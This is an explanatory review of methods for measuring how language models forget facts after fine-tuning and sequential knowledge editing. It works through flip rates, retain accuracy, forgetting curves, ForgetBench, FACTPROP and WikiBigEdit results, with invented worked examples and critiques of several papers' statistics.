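Many papers report scores on general exams such as MMLU before and after training. A stable score is evidence that the model still works, but it doesn't show that the model kept any particular fact. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) argues that recalling one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

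One study compared models' answers before and after training, question by question, on 12 public benchmarks, for almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with more of it on questions about culture and general knowledge. Many wrong answers in maths also became right. In an average over all the questions, these gains would offset the lost facts.

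An exam score can also fall without any loss of facts. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) taught several small models about invented future events. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell most in maths, computer science and chemistry, where many questions contain formulas or code.

Most of these exams are multiple choice, so some apparent losses are lucky guesses that the model didn't repeat. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many from the accuracy before training (a), the accuracy after it (b) and the number of options (k):

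chance losses = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).

If accuracy on a four-option exam falls from 80% to 70%, the estimate is 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2% of all questions. Subtracting that from a raw loss of 10% leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.)

This correction is probably too small, because it assumes that the questions a model guesses on before training are unrelated to those it gets wrong afterwards. Suppose a model knows the same 73.3% of the answers before and after training and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is 80% both times, and on average 5% of all questions go from right to wrong through guessing alone, but the correction would subtract only 1.3%. Questions that require a written answer reduce the problem, since a random guess is rarely right.

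### Scoring the change

The invented answers below show how much the choice of score matters.

| Question | Right answer | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Space Needle | Seattle | Seattle | Portland | lost |
| City of the Louvre | Paris | Paris | Lyon | lost |
| Capital of Uganda | Kampala | Kampala | Kampala | kept |
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | gained |
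| Capital of Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | Ankara | gained |
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa | Toronto | Montreal | wrong both times |

The model gets three of the six questions right before the update and three right after it, so the net change in accuracy is zero. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) writes this change, in percentage points, as

Δ = 100 × (G − L)/N,

where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of questions. Here G and L are both 2. They could also both be 0 or 3 with the same accuracies, so nobody can work out L from accuracy before and after.

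The flip rate divides the losses by the number of answers that were right beforehand, which gives 2/3. Harmon and colleagues divide by the number of questions, which gives 2/6. "67% forgetting" in one paper and "33% forgetting" in another may therefore describe the same losses. RK@k, from the ranking benchmark, resembles one minus the flip rate but is more lenient when k is above 1.

Retain accuracy, which De Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021, also counts predictions that were wrong beforehand. In the table only Kampala stays the same, so retain accuracy is 1/6. De Cao and colleagues argue that a company may have analysed and tested a model's predictions before releasing it, so any unplanned change is undesirable. That is a good reason to use the score for a deployed product, but it is too harsh as a measure of forgetting because it counts the corrected capitals of Australia and Turkey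 as damage.

These scores diverged widely in their own results. They fine-tuned all layers of a question-answering model to change individual answers. On average, only 67.55% of the other predictions stayed the same, but accuracy fell by just 4.5% of its earlier value. Some of the changed predictions must have gone from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

The neighbourhood test in CounterFact measures only whether an edit spreads to similar subjects. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, the edit changes the singer Selma Kurz's workplace from Vienna to London. The model passes if it still assigns a higher probability to Vienna than to London as the workplace of the philosopher Leibniz.

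Like CounterFact's other two-object tests, this test can miss damage that involves a third answer. If Berlin replaced Vienna as the model's top answer for Leibniz, the model could still pass, but the flip rate would count the change as a loss. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a harder version, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before the prompt. It can miss the same kind of damage.

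Change in log-likelihood measures damage before it alters any answer. For an answer of one token it is

Δℓ = log p(before) − log p(after),

where p is the probability of the right answer and a positive value means a loss of confidence. For longer answers, experimenters usually average over the tokens. In the earlier Space Needle example, where Seattle fell from 0.80 to 0.45 but stayed on top, Δℓ is 0.58. The reverse can happen too. If the right answer falls from 0.40 to 0.38 while a rival rises to 0.39, the answer flips although Δℓ is only 0.05.

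The flip rate is a good measure of what users will notice, and the log-likelihood is a useful early warning. Net accuracy change is a poor measure of forgetting by itself, but it is informative alongside separate counts of gains and losses. These counts also require a stable way of generating answers. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model could have produced flips between two runs. Running the original model twice would show how many flips occur without fine-tuning.

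### How many facts are enough

Suppose 300 randomly chosen retained facts all survive an update. If the true flip rate were p, the chance of seeing no flips would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.00994. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore shows only that the flip rate is below about 1%. A model that knows 100,000 facts of the kind tested could still have lost up to about 1,000 of them.

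If none of n tested facts flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is approximately 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 facts. Estimates from small groups are much less certain. If 10 of 30 facts flip, the estimated rate is 33%, plus or minus about 17 percentage points.

These calculations treat each fact as an independent observation, which is reasonable for a single update and a random retain set. Testing a thousand facts after one update gives a precise result for that update but doesn't show how the next one will behave. To describe a method, an experimenter needs to test many updates and base the margin of error on how much the results differ between them.

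### Damage among linked facts

Zhang and colleagues used FACTPROP, their collection of triples, to study how far the damage from one update extends. The triples form a graph that connects 100,015 entities through 39 types of relation. A language model proposed triples, starting from seeds such as the developer of Minecraft, and the researchers kept those they could verify in Wikidata. Facts are neighbours if they share an entity, so the capital of France and the city of the Louvre are one link apart because both facts include Paris.

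Each update replaced a true object with a plausible false one. The training data contained 150 questions and answers about the false fact, 400 about true facts from distant parts of the graph, and 100 on other subjects. The last two groups were meant to protect unrelated knowledge. The researchers trained LoRA weights of rank 20 on two kinds of attention matrix, for up to eight passes through the data. Changing one fact therefore took up to about 1,300 training steps, but training stopped early if the loss became very small.

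They then sampled up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links and kept those the original model had answered correctly. The rates below cover all distances.

| Model | Tests of known facts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28,267 | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38,177 | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31,948 | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40,587 | 21.3% |
| All four | 138,979 | 36.0% |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The largest model had the lowest rate, although a caption in the paper describes the smallest as the most resistant.

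#### Popular answers

The study's main claim is about a fact's popularity, which Zhang and colleagues define as the number of facts in the graph that share its object. For example, the popularity of (France, capital, Paris) is the number of triples with Paris as their object. This count correlates moderately with how often a name appears in Wikipedia (0.41) and weakly with its page views (0.26).

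In all four models, known facts with popular objects flipped more often than those with rare objects, whether the update concerned a popular or a rare fact. Earlier research found that rare facts are harder to learn and, when newly learned, harder to keep. The new result doesn't contradict this, because it applies to facts that a model already answers correctly.

Guessing might explain part of the pattern. The United States is the most popular object in the graph, and a model can often answer "United States" correctly without knowing anything about the subject. Such answers may flip easily because no firm knowledge supports them. Asking each question several times before the update would help rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their measure captures the popularity of an entity, not of a whole fact, and that the type of relation may also affect the results.

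They also report that updates to popular facts damage more of the graph, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. This claim is weaker, because in a later experiment the average flip rate was highest after updates to rare facts, where it should have been lowest. The rate was 85.1% for rare facts, 77.1% for facts of average popularity and 80.5% for popular facts, with ten updates in each group.

#### Similar names

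A model might confuse similar names, for example by applying an update about Apple Inc. to Apple Corps. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the spelling of the updated entity's name with that of each neighbour, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Similarity of names | Share of tests | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% |
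| 0.8 or more | 0.8% | 63.5% |

Very similar names raised the risk, but they were too rare to account for much of the damage. The correlation between similarity and flipping was 0.05 overall, and it averaged almost zero among neighbours of the same update at the same distance.

#### Protecting popular facts

If popular facts are the most vulnerable, protecting them during training may help. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 questions with popular answers and added a penalty to the training loss when the model's output probabilities on those questions moved away from their original values. They compared this with protecting rare facts, random facts or none. The table gives flip rates in percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

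| Protected facts | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Random | 82.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Rare | 92.5 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 | 71.6 |
| Popular | 81.1 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Protecting popular facts worked best on average, but the model still lost more than two thirds of its previously correct answers. Protecting rare facts also worked better than protecting random ones, so the benefit doesn't simply rise with popularity.

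The researchers repeated the comparison with batches of 100 edits from CounterFact and MQuAKE, on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma. Protecting popular facts gave the lowest flip rate in all four cases. For Qwen on MQuAKE, it reduced the rate from 89.7% to 41.4%. For Gemma on MQuAKE, however, protecting random facts raised the rate from 9.3% to 35.1%. A penalty for changing old answers should not raise the flip rate, so results from single batches may vary a great deal.

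### Did the new fact cause the flips?

A long training run can damage a model whatever it teaches, and a flip rate doesn't separate that damage from the effect of the new fact. The high flip rate of 36% after a change to one fact could therefore come from either or both.

Zhang and colleagues tested every updated model on 50 unrelated questions and write that stable performance on these would rule out a general collapse, but they don't report the results. Fifty questions would have been enough for a rough answer, because if unrelated facts also flipped 36% of the time, about 18 of 50 known answers would have become wrong.

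Their other results suggest that much of the damage was general. After the first link, distance made little difference. In the unprotected runs on Qwen3.5-9B, 79.6% of known facts flipped at two links and 74.6% at five. If errors spread from fact to fact along the links, the rate should fall faster. In the experiments with 100 edits, the test facts were all about entities that appeared in none of the edits. Without protection, 76.5% to 89.9% of them flipped in three of the four cases, and 9.3% flipped in the fourth, Gemma on MQuAKE. These runs combined 100 edits, so they don't measure the rate after a single edit.

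Some flips may reflect a change in how the model phrases its replies rather than a loss of knowledge. Replies had to match an accepted answer exactly, so a right answer in a longer sentence would count as wrong. Harmon and colleagues saw a similar problem in models trained on code. These models could answer a question about a US president and then add lines of code, which made it hard for the scoring program to find the answer.

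A better control would repeat each training run with the true object in place of the false one, keeping the number of steps, question style and LoRA settings the same. If 30% of known facts still flipped, the false fact would account for only about 6 of the 36 percentage points.

Without such a control, the pooled rate is a fair measure of the total harm from this training recipe, but not of errors spreading from one fact to its neighbours. The comparisons between popular and rare neighbours are more reliable because both groups went through the same training runs.

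### New facts as a cause of forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues controlled for the effect of training with the run described earlier, which had no new facts. Their experiment follows a 2024 paper by Gekhman, Yona and others, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, which found that models start to give wrong answers to familiar questions as they learn unfamiliar facts. That paper also introduced the method of asking each question repeatedly to sort facts into four levels, from "highly known" to "unknown".

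In the repeat of the experiment, the model learned the question-and-answer format during the first one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the retain set rose to 93%. Forgetting began when it started to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the retain set fell until the model had learned nearly all of them. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters behaved the same way. Their final accuracy on the retain set was 85% to 86% when the training data included the unknown facts and 95% to 97% when it didn't.

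The model was more likely to forget facts it knew less firmly. The small model's accuracy on "maybe known" facts, which it answers correctly only with some prompts, fell by about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for highly known facts. A retain set that contains only highly known facts will therefore understate forgetting.

The control runs also caused some forgetting. Accuracy on the facts that the model knew most weakly started at about 15% to 17%. It fell to 4% or 5% when the training data contained only highly known facts, but stayed near 14% when the data also contained unknown facts. Training can therefore cause forgetting even without unknown facts in the data, and the measured amount depends on which facts the experimenter tests.

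#### Why some new facts do more damage

To find out what makes new facts harmful, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. When there were a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points after training on the name-like places and by at most 4 points after training on the codes.

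This is a stronger control than leaving the new facts out, because both models learned the same number of facts in the same format. The result counts against the ideas that the model had run out of capacity to store facts and that any training on unknown facts teaches a model to make up answers.

The researchers then made the names gradually less realistic by replacing one or two parts of each name with fragments of code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured overlap as the similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and those of real cities.

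| Invented names | Overlap with real cities | Fall in accuracy after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each subject has an internal vector, and training on a new fact changes the score of an answer for an old subject by

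change = learning rate × answer effect × overlap between the two subjects.

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two places have similar vectors. If "Greece" then scores higher than "Italy", the model forgets that Milan is in Italy. The vector for a random code overlaps little with Milan's, so teaching the model a fact about the code hardly affects Milan. The formula is meant to predict which facts will do more damage, not how much they will do.

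This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of similar names in FACTPROP, because the two studies measure different things. The model represents both "Bergadena" and "Milan" as cities, but a comparison of spelling can't detect that similarity because the names have few letters in common. The FACTPROP result therefore doesn't rule out interference between related entities. Measuring the overlap between internal representations for the same 139,000 tests would be more informative.

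If overlap causes the forgetting, preventing the new facts from changing other answers should reduce it. Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of a copy saved after the first epoch. Final accuracy on the retain set was 90.8%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. The best LoRA run reached 83.4% on the retain set.

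#### Which "before" to use

Accuracy on old facts often rises before it falls, so the measured loss depends on the baseline. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned their small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested it on 229 known facts. Accuracy began at 82.1%, peaked at 86.9% and ended at 79.5%, a loss of 2.6 points from the start or 7.4 points from the peak.

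The starting score may be too low because the model hasn't yet learned the format, and the peak score may be too high because it is the best of several noisy measurements. A fairer baseline would be the score of a model trained only on the format and tested at a point chosen in advance.

### Lost confidence without a wrong answer

Zheng and colleagues measured forgetting as the change in log-likelihood. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, Synapse, which trains on synthetic news articles, pairs of better and worse answers, and general instruction data. For the retain set, they started with 300 questions about real historical events that were not in the training data and kept the 151 on which the original model had the lowest loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer).

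| Method | Mean change in loss, old facts | Old facts with higher loss | Mean change in loss, new facts | New facts with lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +0.81 | 94.7% | +0.09 | 26.2% |
| Synapse | +0.47 | 68.9% | −1.46 | 93.8% |

An increase of 0.81 means that, on a typical question, the probability of each token in the right answer fell to about 44% of its earlier value, compared with about 63% with Synapse.

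The shares of 94.7% and 68.9% count any drop in the probability of the right answer, not just changes from right to wrong. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as worse, though no user would notice it. The selection of facts also raises these shares, because an answer with a probability of 0.99 can fall much further than it can rise. Even small random changes to the weights could therefore raise the loss on most of the 151 facts.

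Accuracy on PopQA, a set of general factual questions, fell from 33.0% to 31.1% after the researchers used Synapse to add 542 facts to Llama 3.1 8B. This is a net change measured on different facts, so gains on some questions may hide losses on others. Still, the small drop shows why the 68.9% should not be read as the share of knowledge that the model lost.

The methods are also hard to compare because ordinary fine-tuning barely taught the model anything; the average loss on the new facts rose slightly. Synapse did better on both old and new facts, so it didn't protect the old ones just by learning less, but a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap. Zheng and colleagues credit both the paired answers and the general instruction data for the smaller loss of confidence. Adding the same instruction data to ordinary fine-tuning would show how much of the benefit comes from the data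 alone.

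## Forgetting over a long sequence of updates

If each update makes a model lose 1% of the facts that earlier updates stored, a fact has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred later updates. The damage from a single update is easy to miss, because a test of 100 facts would usually find one loss or none. Real sequences are less regular. Some models remain stable for hundreds of updates and then collapse, and some facts return after the model seemed to have lost them. Experimenters can't predict any of this from one before-and-after test, so they have to keep re-testing the old facts as updates accumulate.

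### A matrix of facts and checkpoints

The results of such an experiment form a matrix, with a column for each fact and a row for each checkpoint the experimenter tests. In this invented example, the experimenter stores six facts one at a time and, after every second update, tests all the facts stored so far. A 1 marks a correct answer.

| Tested after | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 | Fact 5 | Fact 6 |
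|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 updates | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 updates | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 6 updates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column follows one fact over time. The last entry in each row shows whether the model has learned the newest fact. If those entries turn to 0 in later rows, the model is losing its ability to store new facts, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones.

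*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines several scores on this matrix. Z[t, i] is the result on fact i at checkpoint t, and a fact's age Δ is the number of updates since the model learned it.

- Edit success is the average of Z for the newest fact at each checkpoint.
- Retention is the share of all earlier facts that the model gets right at a checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints.
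- The forgetting curve F(Δ) is the share of right answers in all tests of facts with age Δ.
- The half-life is the smallest age at which the curve has fallen to half of F(0) or less.
- Temporal consistency is the share of right answers at one checkpoint that are still right at the next.

In the example, edit success is 1 because the newest fact is right in all three rows. The shares of earlier facts that are right are 1/1, 2/3 and 2/5, so retention is 0.69. The forgetting curve is:

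| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The half-life is therefore 2. Five right answers have a later test and two of them survive it, so temporal consistency is 0.4.

Retention is much higher than the model's final accuracy on earlier facts, which is 0.4, because the early checkpoints count as much as the late ones even though they cover fewer facts, all of them recent. The bottom row shows how accurate the model still is at the end.

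The rise in the curve at age 4 comes from a single test of fact 2. High ages always have few tests, because only the earliest facts reach them. Gu and colleagues smooth the curve by averaging it over blocks of ten ages.

The curve also mixes two causes of failure: the age of the fact and the total number of updates the model has had. A fact can reach age 400 only in a model that has had more than 400 updates. If the model breaks down after its 150th update and gets everything wrong from then on, the curve falls with age even though age did not cause the failures. Comparing facts of the same age at different checkpoints separates the two causes, since even the newest facts fail after a breakdown.

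### Five hundred edits in ForgetBench

Gu and colleagues made 500 edits in sequence to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested all earlier edits after every tenth edit. The editing methods were MEMIT, AlphaEdit, WISE (which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights and routes questions to it) and UltraEdit (which calculates each change without training). They stopped at 500 edits because most combinations of model and method degraded badly beyond that point.

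In the simpler of their two tests, each edit changes the age of an invented person, such as Benjamin White's from 50 to 37. AlphaEdit had by far the best retention on all four models:

| Model | Edit success | Retention | Half-life, in edits | Accuracy on rewordings minus accuracy on original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.275 | 39 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.733 | 236 | −0.161 |
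| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.885 | 452 | −0.559 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 1.00 | 0.979 | over 500 | −0.930 |

The same editor with the same kind of facts has a half-life of 39 edits on one model and more than 500 on another, so the half-life depends on the model as well as the editor. The low score on Llama 3 looks like a general breakdown, not just a loss of the edited ages, because fewer than a third of the words in the model's replies were valid English words or numbers.

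DeepSeek-R1 has nearly perfect retention, but only when a question is worded as it was in training. After hundreds of edits, it could still answer "How old is Benjamin White?", but its accuracy on reworded questions like "What is Benjamin White's age?" was only about 5%. Llama 3.1 answered fewer of the original questions but far more of the reworded ones. A forgetting curve that uses only the training prompt would rank DeepSeek-R1 above Llama 3.1, which is the wrong order for most practical purposes.

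Retention for the other three editors never exceeded 0.07. But their edit success was at most 0.20, so the model mostly had little to forget. Edit success is also based on only 50 facts, one per checkpoint, so its margin of error is up to 14 percentage points.

Temporal consistency is the least informative of the scores. A model that kept one fact out of 500 through every checkpoint and lost the others before their first test would get a perfect 1. On Qwen2.5, MEMIT scored 0.986 with a retention of 0.059, while AlphaEdit scored 0.792 with a retention of 0.885. Gu and colleagues attribute MEMIT's high score to predictions that never change, but their formula leaves out facts that stay wrong, so unchanging wrong answers should not raise the score.

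The harder test asks about relationships in a simulated social network, such as which user followed one person and shared a certain post. Some editors did much better on this test. UltraEdit's retention on Llama 3 rose from 0.032 to 0.557, and Gu and colleagues suggest that the model can reach an answer through connected people and events. The format probably explains part of the rise, because the questions have four options and guessing would give 0.25. WISE's retention on the two Llama models was barely higher, at 0.276 and 0.258. Corrected for guessing, UltraEdit's 0.557 becomes 0.41. The half-life is also meaningless when edit success is low. WISE started at 0.30 on Llama 3, and half of that is below the guessing rate.

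### Writing twenty facts into Qwen3

ForgetBench covers only specialised editors. O'Neill and colleagues studied the same problem with ordinary fine-tuning, using invented facts such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled. They wrote twenty facts, one at a time, into Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next, without training on earlier facts again.

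The comparison used two kinds of training data. Repeated statements give the same sentence about a fact repeatedly in two fixed formats. Varied examples are 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in an everyday situation, and a contrast with common belief.

The test questions did not appear in training and came in five types:

| Type | Question | Strictly right answer |
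|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's phase behaviour? | The metal turns liquid below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What effect does a temperature under −10 °C have on Zorvathine? | It makes the metal melt |
| Application | How can someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine container for liquid nitrogen stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
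| Counterfactual | How does its response to cooling differ from other metals'? | It melts |

Strict grading requires the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts a reply that states the relevant fact without drawing the conclusion. If the model answers the container question with "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C", the reply is correct only under lenient grading. The difference between the two accuracies shows how often the model can recite a fact but not use it.

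After a single write, this difference was 26 to 28 percentage points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 with varied examples. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the last three question types. Replacing the repeated statement with 24 varied recall and paraphrase texts cut the difference from 27.4 points to 5.4, although none of those texts showed the fact in use.

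After all twenty writes, O'Neill and colleagues went back to facts 1 to 19 and measured strict accuracy on every type except counterfactual questions.

| Training used for every fact | Strict accuracy on earlier facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

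In distillation, the model learns to imitate a "teacher", here a copy of itself with the new fact in its prompt. The model retained more when it trained on its own answers than on the teacher's, and more still when it trained directly on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, retention was 2.9% after training on repeated statements and 36.8% after training on varied examples.

Part of the gap between 1% and 46% may not be due to forgetting, because a model trained on repeated statements already does worse on the strict test just after it learns a fact, before any later updates.

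#### Later updates decide what survives

O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by varying the training for the original fact and for the later facts separately. They trained the model on one original fact and then on ten later ones, and repeated this for 24 original facts with three random seeds. The table shows strict accuracy on the original fact at the end of the sequence.

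| Original fact trained on | Later facts trained on repeated statements | Later facts trained on varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the original fact changed that accuracy by −2.4 points (interval −9.2 to 4.1), which is no clear effect. How long a fact lasts therefore depends mostly on the updates that follow it. A paper that reports retention after ten updates has to specify what those updates contained, and a fact stored using varied examples can still be lost if later updates don't use them.

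The researchers also tried to reduce interference by penalising overlap between the inputs that successive LoRA adapters respond to. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit. The overlap was already tiny before the penalty (0.0076, where 1 means identical), so the experiment had little room to show an improvement.

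#### What remains of the lost facts

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of one standard sentence for each fact. They rescaled it so that 0 is the value in the original model and 1 is the value just after the fact was written. For example, if the log-probability rises from −30 to −10 and later falls to −16, the rescaled value is 0.7.

With repeated statements, 54 combinations of fact and seed failed every strict question after the twentieth write. In those cases, a median of 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained, so a test based on log-probability would show much less forgetting than a test based on answers. Of the 327 wrong answers, 225 (69%) contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. These results don't show whether the model could be made to give the correct answers again.

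#### How far the result goes

O'Neill and colleagues point out that they did not control the size of the updates. Training for 24 steps on one sentence changes the weights more than training for 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. Variety may therefore help partly by making each update smaller. Repeating the comparison with equal weight changes would show whether it does. Most of the invented facts also contradict facts the model already stores, so the results may differ for ordinary new facts.

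The sequence of updates also damaged the model's general abilities. After twenty writes with varied examples, the better method, average accuracy on 100 unrelated maths, knowledge and formatting questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model's accuracy in using unfamiliar invented facts given in the prompt fell from 83.3% to 73.9%. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be a decline in the model's ability to answer questions of any kind. Almost 19 points on general questions is also a large loss for storing twenty facts, whatever the retention score.

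### Cycling through all the facts

Yang and colleagues found that a model stores far more facts when fine-tuning repeatedly passes through the whole collection than when it finishes each fact before moving to the next.

To see where the losses occur, they divided 1,000 facts from the zsRE dataset into five groups and tracked each group's success rate in Llama 3 8B with the fine-tuning method FT-M.

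| Procedure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time, after the last group | 51% | 71% | 76% | 86% | 96% |
| Cycling, after five passes | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The upper row is the bottom row of a results matrix, and it shows steady overwriting, with less surviving from earlier groups. Its average is close to this procedure's overall success rate of 75.3%, compared with 99.7% for cycling. Almost half of the oldest facts were gone, which the average alone does not show.

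Cycling raised AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5% on the same facts, but two other methods stayed at or below 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that one of the two trains only on the last token of each answer and the other allows too few weights to change.

#### Batch size and layer

With cycling alone, the model also lost much of its general ability. The unedited Llama model averaged 57.3% on five general tests. FT-M reduced this to 28.3% when it trained on one fact at a time, and to 39.3% when it cycled through the facts but still adjusted the weights after every example. Averaging the gradient over a batch of examples before each adjustment preserved much more of the general ability, but slightly lowered success on rewordings.

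Yang and colleagues then looked for the best part of the model to train. In Llama they tried 160 locations, five components in each of 32 layers. Nearly all gave almost perfect success on the training prompts, so that score didn't help them choose. Success on rewordings peaked in the early layers, but the model best kept its general ability when they trained one small matrix in a later layer. They prioritised general ability, reasoning that more varied training data can improve performance on rewordings.

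The resulting method, LocFT-BF, combines cycling, batches and a single trained location. After 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, its success rate was 99.0%, compared with 66.7% for the best specialised editor, and its general score of 57.0% was almost the same as the unedited model's. AlphaEdit reached 64.5% on Llama 3 but only 2.7% on Qwen2.5. In ForgetBench, which used fewer edits, AlphaEdit did much better on Qwen2.5 than on Llama 3, so an editor's results on one model and sequence length evidently don't reliably predict its results on another.

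They call full fine-tuning too destructive for repeated editing. Their zsRE results fit that description for Llama, whose general score fell to 40.4%, and for Mistral, whose score fell from 44.8% to 16.1%. But Qwen2.5's score rose slightly, from 58.5% to 59.1%.

The largest run stored 100,000 zsRE facts in a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters. The model succeeded on 99.8% of the training prompts and 57.6% of the rewordings, and its general score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. Yang and colleagues used these general tests in place of a retain set of individual facts. The tests show that the model still worked, but they give little evidence about which older facts had changed.

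#### Does this solve the sequential problem?

Cycling requires all the facts to be available together. When facts arrive over time, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each one to a stored collection and fine-tuning on the whole collection again, or first collecting new facts into small batches. They argue that real edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time, and that even a large collection of edits is tiny compared with the original training text.

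Retraining on all past edits with each update is sensible for a developer, who can easily keep a file of them, but the amount of training grows quickly. If 1,000 facts arrive one at a time and each triggers one pass through all the facts so far, the model processes 500,500 examples, compared with 1,000 for a single pass at the end. Waiting for groups of 100 reduces the total to 5,500.

The experiments with cycling don't show whether a model can keep a fact that it never sees again, because the model keeps seeing every target fact until training ends. The comparison with specialised editors is also uneven, because an editor that works through a stream doesn't revisit its earlier edits. A fairer comparison would give each editor the same stored collection, or run LocFT-BF without it.

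Replay, or revisiting old examples during training, is a well-known remedy for forgetting. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) measured its effect on previously learned behaviour rather than on single facts. In one experiment, plain fine-tuning of a Mistral model on a new task reduced its accuracy on the old task from 100% to 5.4%. When the training included other examples of the old task, accuracy fell only to 97.8%. Accuracy on the new task was about the same, at 92.4% without replay and 93.8% with it. Replay still left some losses, with accuracy on the old task at 74.0% on a stricter test.

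### Half a million real changes

The experiments so far use invented or deliberately false facts. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduces WikiBigEdit, a much larger benchmark built from real changes. It contains 506,035 questions with answers, made from triples that were added or altered between successive Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024. The questions arrive in eight batches of about 27,000 to 122,000. Each changed fact comes with a question about a similar fact that should stay the same, and the benchmark also tests rewordings and questions that combine two changed facts.

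On Llama 2 7B, the accuracy of the specialised editors ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits, early in the first batch. WISE did not collapse, but by 10,000 edits its accuracy had gradually returned to that of the unedited model.

Thede and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters for ten passes through each batch, without returning to earlier batches. A developer who kept no old data might apply Yang and colleagues' advice in much this way. The method worked fairly well for about the first 100,000 questions, but accuracy then fell towards the level of the unedited model, and sometimes below it, even on the batch the model had just trained on. Repeating each batch therefore only delays the problem, and the model gets worse at learning new facts as well as at keeping old ones.

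Blending the new adapter weights with the earlier ones after each batch, instead of keeping the new ones unchanged, helped a great deal. The blended model learned less at first, but overtook ordinary LoRA after about 100,000 questions and forgot very little. Training on later batches sometimes improved its answers to questions from earlier batches.

Researchers measure such effects with backward transfer. If R_ij is the accuracy on batch j after training on batch i, and there are K batches, it is

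backward transfer = Σ_{j<K} (R_Kj − R_jj) / (K − 1).

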